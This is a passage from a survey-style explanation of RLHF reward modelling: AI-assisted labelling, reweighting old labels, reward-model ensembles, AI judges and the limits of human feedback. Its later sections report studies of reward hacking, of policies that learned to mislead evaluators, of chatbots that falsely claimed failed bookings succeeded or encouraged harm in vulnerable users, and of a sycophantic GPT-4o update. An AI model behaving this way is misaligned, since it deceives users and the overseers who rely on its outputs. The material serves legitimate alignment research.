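Human effort can go further if an AI labels the easy pairs. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed a way to find the AI's probable mistakes without asking people to check everything:

1. A general-purpose language model labels every pair.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels.
3. Software ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support the AI's label. Pairs near the bottom, where the scores contradict the label, are the most likely mistakes.
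4. The software reverses the labels at the very bottom, and people relabel a batch of pairs just above them.
5. The researchers train a new reward model on the human labels and the well-supported AI labels, leaving out many of the doubtful ones, and go back to step 3.

This works because a mistaken label usually conflicts with the pattern in the other labels. On HH-RLHF, a public dataset of Anthropic's comparisons, the method raised accuracy from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels alone to 89.6% when people labelled 6% of the pairs. On a dataset of summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when they labelled 7%. The same number of human labels on random pairs barely helped. Each targeted label improved accuracy about 16 times as much on HH-RLHF and about 5 times as much on the summaries.

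Choosing the right pairs was not enough by itself. In step 5, the researchers also repeated each human label several times so that the far more numerous AI labels would not outweigh it. After five cycles, accuracy on HH-RLHF was 87.7% with this repetition and the doubtful AI labels removed, compared with 75.8% with neither measure. Spreading the human labels over several cycles worked better than collecting them all at once, by up to 4.2 points, but splitting them into still smaller batches had no clear benefit.

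An accuracy of 89.6% is surprisingly high, since Anthropic's reward model predicted only 67% to 74% of new human choices. Xu and colleagues probably tested theirs on cleaner or easier labels. They also report that a policy trained on their labels did better than one trained entirely on human labels, although another language model judged the comparisons. The first policy won 58.1% of its comparisons with a fine-tuned model, and the second won 55.7% against the same model.

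The method is also better at finding isolated mistakes than consistent ones. If the AI always prefers longer responses, the reward model will learn this preference, and the wrong labels will look well supported. Xu and colleagues have people check some of the best-supported labels, less than 0.1% of the data. This check should reveal a severe bias but could easily miss a subtle one.

*CoAct* (2026) extends this division of labour. In each cycle, the language model labels some of its own responses, and an outside judge labels a selected few. Developers can also choose whom to ask. A 2026 statistical survey, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes methods that select the pair and the annotator together, since the value of a question depends partly on who answers it.

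### How many labels a language model needs now

According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier methods of choosing comparisons for language models cut the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five. Results from 2026 range from no saving, compared with random pairs from the current policy, to a saving of about tenfold, compared with a fixed dataset. For a model with 8 or 9 billion parameters and a broad mix of prompts, 5,000 to 20,000 well-chosen comparisons now seem able to replace 60,000 to 200,000 ordinary ones. At one minute per comparison, a person would need about 330 hours to make 20,000 and about 3,300 hours to make 200,000.

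These numbers could change considerably with real annotators, because programs supplied the labels behind both ends of that estimate. They could also change with larger models. None of these studies trained a policy with more than 9 billion parameters, and Oh and colleagues think larger models, which start with more knowledge, may benefit even less from clever selection.

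## Making old labels last longer

Even the most efficient ways of choosing questions need someone to answer them while the policy trains. Developers who have only a fixed set of old labels can still try to keep the reward model usable for longer. They can give the most relevant labels more weight, use more conservative reward estimates where labels are scarce, or have another AI model label the policy's new responses.

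### Giving relevant labels more weight

As a policy changes, some old comparisons become more relevant than others. If a chatbot has started to write more technical answers, old comparisons of technical answers are a better guide to its current behaviour than comparisons of simple ones. Statisticians call the standard correction importance weighting, and Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply it to reward models. They multiply the loss on each comparison by a weight:

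$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w \mid x)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write the preferred response, and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the comparison gets a weight of six. The weights depend only on the two policies' probabilities, so calculating them requires no new responses or judgments.

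Reweighting the old labels can help because a reward model of limited size can't match people's preferences everywhere. Training finds the compromise that works best on the responses in the data, which came from the starting policy. More labels of the same kind would only refine that compromise. Reweighting shifts it towards the responses the policy writes now.

Retraining the reward model after every policy update would be ideal, but it would take far too much computing. Ackermann and colleagues retrained it after every 100,000 training samples. They also based the KL penalty on distance from the latest policy instead of the starting one, since the new reward model should be accurate near the latest policy. A gold model with 8 billion parameters labelled about 278,000 pairs and later judged how often each policy's responses beat the reference responses in the dataset. The table compares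 ordinary reinforcement learning with a version that retrained the reward model twice.

| Task and policy | Ordinary training | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

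The first row is an average of three runs, and the others are single runs. Computing time rose by 19% where the researchers measured it. In a longer test, the win rate levelled off, at 74.4% with three retrainings and 74.9% with four.

It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from the weights. Raw weights vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 and capped them. As a result, no comparison could gain more than about 0.2% in weight, and one that had become a billion times less likely still kept 98% of its weight. In a separate test, the new KL penalty alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. Some of the remaining gain may come from retraining itself, because a retrained reward model may not share the errors that the policy has learned to exploit. Testing a reward model retrained with equal weights would settle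 the question, but the paper doesn't include that test.

### How few labels may be left

Flattening is necessary because a few labels can otherwise dominate. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labels. The policy has moved away from the responses in 990 of them, which now have a weight of 0.1, and towards the responses in the other ten, which have a weight of 90. A standard formula gives the effective sample size, or the number of equally weighted labels that would be about as informative:

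$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{999^2}{81{,}010} \approx 12$$

The developer has 1,000 labels but is in effect training on about 12. Each of the ten relevant labels carries 9% of the total weight, so one careless label could badly distort the reward model. Flattening the weights makes the effective sample larger but also undoes the correction.

| Power applied to the weights | Effective sample size | Share of the total weight on the ten relevant labels |
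|---|---|---|
| 1 (no flattening) | 12 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 167 | 23% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1% |

When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted comparisons for DPO, they capped the weights instead, because extreme values can make training unstable. Capping has the same trade-off.

Reweighting old labels can't help with behavior that nobody has labeled. In the table-clearing example, nobody had judged a clip of the robot sweeping plates onto the floor, so there was no label to count more heavily. With language models, a trained policy's typical responses can be so rare under the starting policy, as they were at Anthropic, that no realistic dataset would contain them. A large enough sample from the starting policy would in principle include them, because a language model gives every possible response some probability.

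Reweighting therefore saves a round of labelling when the policy has moved only moderately. A developer can calculate the effective sample size of the unflattened weights without collecting new labels. Once it falls to a few dozen, new labels will probably help more than any reweighting of the old ones. Reweighting also requires the probability of each response under the policy that generated it, which developers often don't have for public datasets that mix responses from many models.

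### Distrusting scores that reward models disagree about

The reward models in an ensemble tend to make different errors, especially on unfamiliar responses. Developers can use the resulting disagreement to choose questions and to keep a policy from exploiting one model's mistakes.

The simplest method is to average the scores. More cautious methods use the lowest score, or subtract from the average a penalty that grows with the variance. The following scores are invented.

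| Response | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good answer | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| An off-topic answer that one model overrates | 6.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, −0.2 | 1.3 | −0.2 | −1.48 |
| A padded answer that all five overrate | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

The mean ranks the off-topic answer above the good one because a single large error outweighs four sensible scores. Both cautious methods avoid this mistake, but none of the three catches the padded answer.

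Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three methods on a policy with 1.4 billion parameters. A gold model with 7 billion parameters compared responses to 46,000 prompts, and in some experiments the researchers reversed 25% of its labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained five reward models on the same labels. Most of their tests used reward models with 44 million parameters.

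With best-of-n sampling, for n up to 12,500, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than the average for a single reward model when the labels were all correct, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter were wrong. The two cautious methods showed no overoptimization in either case, but using the mean led to overoptimization when some labels were wrong.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious methods reduced it but stopped it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty, which did not noticeably hurt performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong, and the policy ended up clearly worse. Ensembles also helped when the reward models were larger or had more labels to train on.

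### Errors that every reward model shares

The wrong labels in that experiment were random, but people's choices can contain consistent patterns that mislead every reward model in the same way. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human comparisons in *Helping or Herding?* and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per size for each task.

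These reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data but disagreed about new responses. When two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more often, including about responses they both overrated.

Ensembles whose members had different pretraining therefore worked best. In a test of best-of-n sampling on summaries, the responses they selected beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining and 85.3% for the average single model. A larger reward model, not people, judged these comparisons. Pretraining five models takes far more compute than fine-tuning one model five times.

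Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking, but even the best ensembles did not prevent several kinds of it. In the human data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected assistant responses contained lists. After training against an ensemble, about 50% of the policy's responses did. Summaries doubled in length. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, and all the reward models extended this preference far beyond the lengths in the data.

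*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, a policy trained on its mean score approaches the policy that the average of all such reward models would produce. The difference shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of models. Suppose each model overrates padded answers by 2 points and has an independent random error of about 1 point. Averaging 100 models reduces the random error to about 0.1 points, but the average still overrates padded answers by 2 points.

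Choosing a different way to combine the scores doesn't remove the shared error either. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, the lowest score and the variance penalty are all limits or approximations of one formula:

$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \ln \left( \text{average of } e^{-r/\beta} \right)$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, and the average is over the possible rewards $r$ for one response. The result approaches the mean when $\beta$ is very large and the lowest score when $\beta$ is close to zero. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. The padded answer in the table scores between 1.8 and 2.0 for every value of $\beta$, so it always beats the good answer.

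One alternative is to measure how unfamiliar a response is instead of how much the models disagree. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a penalty that grows as a response's internal features move away from those of the starting policy's responses. This could catch an error that every member of an ensemble shares, but it would also penalise a response that is unfamiliar because it is better.

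*UMM-RM* (2025) describes two ways to reduce the computation ensembles need. The models can share most of one network, or their weights can be averaged to make a single model. The results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest a drawback to sharing, since models that share more of their training probably share more of their errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a method that reduces the reward wherever either the models or the human annotators disagree, and reports 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in simple grid worlds. However, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that holding a policy close to its starting point as a precaution during offline training can make reward hacking worse when online training follows.

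An ensemble lets a policy train further on the same labels, but it requires training and running several reward models. Strong disagreement about the policy's current responses is a sign that new labels are needed. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the models also agree when they share an error. People still need to read samples of the policy's responses from time to time, and to compare more of them if they notice something like the sudden increase in lists.

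### Letting an AI judge supply new labels

Reweighting and ensembles both rely on judgments of old responses. An AI judge can compare the responses that the policy writes now. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. A typical version works as follows:

1. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt.
2. Software gives both to a language model, along with written instructions or principles, and asks which is better.
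3. The software asks again with the responses in the opposite order, because judges often favour a response for its position. If the answers conflict, it can record a tie.
4. The resulting labels train a reward model, or train the policy directly.

People still write the judge's instructions and have to check its answers, and the judge has usually been trained on human preferences. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) explains that another AI model can't do this checking, because two models with the same blind spot will agree on the cases where both are wrong.

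The new labels usually come from an unchanged judge. *URPO* (2025) points out that most methods treat the judge as a fixed module, separate from the policy. In effect, the judge is a larger frozen reward model, and a policy can learn to exploit it, as the creative-writing experiments of Raychev's group showed. Using a more capable judge may only delay this exploitation.

### How AI labels compare with human ones

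AI labels have done well in direct comparisons with human labels. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which people compared policies trained on each kind of label. They had no statistically significant preference on summaries or helpful dialogue, but rated the policy trained on AI labels as more harmless. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and an AI judge decided whether 90 responses broke a given rule. The judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, compared with 88.9% agreement between people.

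However, high agreement can hide a consistent error. Human labels tend to be noisy but fairly unbiased, while AI labels tend to be consistent but biased. Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes but does not remove bias.

*The RAT* (2026) shows how little a biased AI judge can add to human labels. The researchers estimated the quality of a question-answering system from 200 human-labelled examples, then added 5,000 AI judgments and corrected for the judge's error rates. This narrowed the uncertainty range only from 0.094 to 0.080. Because the width of the range is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of human labels, about 75 more of them would have narrowed it as much. The judge often accepted wrong answers, so a better one would have added more.

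A few human labels can make a judge much more useful. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses human-labelled comparisons to correct the judge's bias, which worked better than mixing human and AI labels. *DIAL* (2026) combines up to 21 judges and tests calibration with 60 to 300 human labels, depending on the dataset. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), judges came closer to the researchers' own careful labels when they were given human annotations of other responses to the same prompt.

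*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) found that AI labels matched human choices more often when the AI judge scored each response separately than when it compared two responses directly. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people found them easier, but comparisons may not be easier for AI judges.

Calibration can also overfit. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers adjusted a judge's instructions to match 540 human labels, then tested two judges on 108 new ones. On an agreement scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, one judge stayed at 0.71, while the other fell from 0.56 to 0.35. The researchers took this drop, which appeared only on the new labels, as a sign of overfitting.

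### Updating the judge as well

Developers can keep updating a judge. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained judges that write a critique of two responses before choosing one. Developers usually reward such a judge only for the right choice, but it can choose correctly for bad reasons. For many leading models, 20% to 30% of correct choices came with a flawed critique.

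The researchers therefore also rewarded the judge when the main points of its critique matched those in a human-written critique. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, measured the overlap. On 49 critiques that the researchers had checked by hand, GPT-5 mini correctly identified whether the critique was sound 49% of the time on its own and 86% of the time when it had a human critique for comparison.

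Human critiques are expensive, and only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs had them. For the rest, the researchers trained a second reward model, MetaRM, to predict how well the judge's critique would have matched a human one. At every training step, the judge wrote new critiques of pairs that people had already critiqued. The software compared the new critiques with the human ones, updated MetaRM, and then used it to score the judge's critiques of the other pairs.

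Without these updates, MetaRM started out about as accurate as the updated version but became steadily less accurate as the judge's writing changed. In a test where only half the pairs had human critiques, the updated version worked about as well as having human critiques for every pair. In the full experiment, rewarding good critiques raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on new pairs from 71.3% to 73.8%, and raised its scores on six other benchmarks by 0.4 to 3.2 points.

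The judge still learned to exploit the reward. When the reward depended on how many of the humans' points the judge covered, it listed far too many criticisms. With a different measure, it eventually began repeating the same criticism, and Wang and colleagues had to prompt GPT-5 mini to check for repetition.

This method keeps old human work useful for an unusually long time, because one human critique can be used to grade any number of new AI critiques of the same two responses. But those two responses never change, so the updates adapt MetaRM to changes in the judge, not to changes in a chatbot that the judge is helping to train. If the chatbot starts writing a new kind of response, there will be no human critique of it.

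AI judges can supply most of the labels in a large dataset, so developers need only hundreds of human labels, to check the judges, instead of tens of thousands. At one minute each, 300 labels take five hours. But a check covers only the kinds of responses that people saw, so developers need to repeat it on new responses as the policy changes. They also need to repeat it when people's expectations change, which *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) gives as a reason to keep people involved.

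## What fresh human feedback cannot correct

New labels can only bring a reward model closer to people's choices. If it predicts those choices badly, as frozen reward models did on behaviour that nobody had compared, more comparisons will improve it. But people's choices can differ from what they want, because they judge a clip by the wrong feature or can't see the mistake in it. More labels of the same kind then make the reward model better at predicting these mistaken choices.

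### Random mistakes and shared ones

The table gives the chance that, when many people compare the same two clips, most of them choose the worse one. In the middle column, each person presses the wrong key 10% of the time. In the last column, the worse clip looks more impressive, and each person has a 60% chance of choosing it.

| People asked | Majority wrong, random mistakes | Majority wrong, shared mistake |
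|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 75% |
| 101 | Practically 0% | 98% |

Random mistakes cancel out when more people judge the same clip, but if the clip is misleading, asking more people only makes the wrong answer more certain. A reward model is rarely trained on the same pair twice, but it averages over similar pairs in much the same way. More labels also average out the noise from near-ties between good responses.

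Ibarz and colleagues tested the effect of random mistakes by having their program give wrong answers at several rates. At rates of 5% to 10%, which they observed among their human annotators, the mistakes had little effect in most Atari games, but they did serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge, perhaps because so few clips in that game contain reward.

The annotators' judgments also differed from the game's score in consistent ways. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. A missed ball leads to a restart and an easy hit, so the agent could sometimes gain predicted reward by letting the ball drop. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the player died, although the score has no penalty for dying, and the agent became passive. Standing still looks better than dying on the way to a key, and a 1.7-second clip is too short to show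 that a player who stands still makes no progress.

Annotators also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This preference created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless movements instead of exploring.

All of these agents received new human labels throughout training. The Pong agent did significantly better with 6,800 human labels than with 3,400, so part of its shortfall probably came from having too few labels, and not only from the annotators' fondness for hitting the ball. But each of these results comes from a single run.

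### A hand that only appeared to grasp

People can also share a mistake because they all lack the same information. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its hand in front of them, which looked like grasping from the camera. Evaluators had trouble judging depth in flat video, and more comparisons of the same kind of video would have increased the reward for this behavior.

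The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the evaluators to estimate without more practice or more clips.

### Approval without correctness

A language model can mislead evaluators in more ways than a robot hand can. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning.

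In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

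For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. A pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

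| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | All judgments that were wrong, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the answers were barely more correct. The evaluators hadn't become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests than before. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that the evaluator wrote.

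If these evaluators had labelled another round, they would have accepted between 48% and 70% of the wrong answers in the table, rewarding the behaviour that needed correcting.

The size of the effect is in doubt, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut each passage to about 480 tokens before giving it to the policy. In 86% to 88% of cases, the shortened passage didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage. When the policy lacks the information to answer correctly and the reward model can't check the answer, training can teach the policy little except how to sound convincing. The code also truncated roughly a third of the programming problems.

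Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena experiment, but gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, used a newer language model, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but restored the missing and shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the tests with people, so the human error rates in the table still hold for the models that Wen's group trained. But those models mostly had no honest way to improve, so the results are a better guide to tasks that are too hard for both the policy and its evaluators than to ordinary training. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

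### Ratings from users

Chatbot users can rate a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings cost the developer nothing and never become outdated, because they always concern the current model. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a policy learns from such ratings, using language models to simulate the users. In each cycle, the latest version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model held new conversations, the simulated users rated its replies, and the researchers trained it on those ratings.

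Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when told about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted encouragement.

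At first, all the simulated users rewarded such replies. The researchers then had only a minority of the therapy users reward them, those whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity were no worse than before training.

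Adding better human labels made the harmful replies only slightly less common. Williams and colleagues mixed in comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and in some runs such safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. The model still gave harmful replies but did better on safety tests, so it looked safer than it was.

The researchers chose these settings because they expected manipulation to be rewarded there, and the users were not real people. The experiment shows what training can do if a few users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users would reward them. Paid annotators are also harder to target than users, because the policy usually has no information about the person who will judge a response. This protection is weaker when annotators hold the conversation themselves, as they did in Anthropic's weekly rounds.

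### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model agreed with users and flattered them too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

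Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

This is the company's own early assessment, and the company changed several things at once, so the account can't show how much of the problem came from the ratings. But it shows why the trial with users was a poor check. The trial, like the new reward, measured whether people liked the responses.

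The problem seems wider than one update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or broke the law. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Yet they tended to rate sycophantic responses as higher in quality.

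Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for those that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

However, among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses also sometimes gave higher scores to riskier ones. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it. A rating given before they sent the message could not have reflected that regret. Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for harm rather than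 actual harm, and they note that some people may simply want to defer to a chatbot.

### How a slight preference grows

A small bias in people's choices can turn into a large one in the policy, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically. They assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that fits them as well as possible, which removes every error that more labels could correct. They then consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. If $p$ is the probability that people prefer a given response that agrees with the belief to a given response that corrects it, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the average reward for agreeing exceeds the average reward for correcting by

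$$\Delta = \text{average of } \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If people prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in every such pair, $\Delta$ is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Strong preferences affect $\Delta$ more than weak ones. Suppose $p$ is 60% in nine-tenths of pairs, but in the rest the agreeing response is so bad that $p$ is 1%. People choose agreement 54% of the time overall, yet $\Delta$ is about −0.09, so the reward model scores correction slightly higher on average.

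Reinforcement learning then exaggerates the difference. If every agreeing response scores $\Delta$ higher than every correcting one, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty has

$$\text{new odds of agreeing} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting policy agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time and people prefer agreement 60% of the time. With $\beta$ = 0.2, the trained policy agrees 65% of the time. With $\beta$ = 0.1, it agrees 94% of the time, far more often than people prefer agreement.

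To see how common such a bias is, Shapira and colleagues had a language model write 128 responses to each of many prompts containing a false belief, telling it to support the belief in half of them and correct it in the other half. They scored the responses with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the responses that agreed with the false belief scored higher on average. With best-of-n sampling, a larger n made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

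So for most prompts, optimization pushed the model towards correcting the user. The test also covered only finished reward models, so it can't show how much of the bias came from people's labels and how much from the models' failure to recognise the right answer.

One repair based on the same mathematics is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would return the rate of agreement to 20%. But this requires a reliable way to detect such agreement during training, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors too.

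### Clearer instructions and more expert judges

Clearer instructions can help when developers know what people should look for and people can see it. Christiano and colleagues found that asking people to prefer clips in which the four-legged robot stood upright made their labels more useful than the program's. But Ibarz and colleagues told their Atari contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, and some of them still rewarded hits over points. No instruction would have enabled the people evaluating the robot hand to see depth.

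Developers can also change who judges the responses. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that labels favour agreement more strongly when the person who wrote the prompt also compares the responses, because people tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs. Anthropic and Meta both collected many of their comparisons this way. A separate annotator might not share the prompt writer's mistake, though this would not help with misconceptions that most people hold.

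Experts with enough time can catch errors that hurried evaluators miss. The correct answers in Wen's passage task came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. But 20,000 comparisons at one hour each would take one person about ten years of full-time work, so developers can have only a small share of responses checked this carefully.

A small share may still be a useful check. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something wrong with the GPT-4o update that the ratings and automated tests had missed. The company has since said it will give such concerns more weight and block a release over them, even when other measurements look good.

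### Help from other models

Another possibility is to give evaluators AI assistants, so that people still make the judgment but have more to base it on. Researchers have proposed several forms of this:

- In recursive reward modelling, developers first train assistants on easier tasks that people can judge, and then use them to help people judge a harder one. For a question about a long story, one assistant might find the relevant passages and another might check the quotations.
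- In critique, a model points out possible flaws in a response, and the evaluator decides whether they are real.
- In debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

All three depend on flaws being easier to check once someone has pointed them out than to find unaided. If an assistant shares the policy's blind spot, as an AI judge used in place of people might, it won't point out the mistake to the evaluator. An assistant can also invent flaws or argue persuasively for the wrong side.

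There is still little evidence that such help works against a policy that has learned to mislead. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that one study of critiques had included subtle, misleading errors in its tests, but that most work on assisting evaluators had not. In their own programming task, evaluators could run the programs, which is a powerful aid. But the policy had trained on a reward for passing simple tests, and its wrong programs often passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote.

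Wen and colleagues also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used a similar detector on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, and it separated good programs from bad ones with a score of 99.3%, where 50% is chance. The new detector did little better than chance on the models that had learned through ordinary training to mislead people.

AI filters had mixed results against manipulation. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to detect harmful replies and removed those conversations from the training data. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel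 in such bad weather, and the filter was much less likely to flag those replies.
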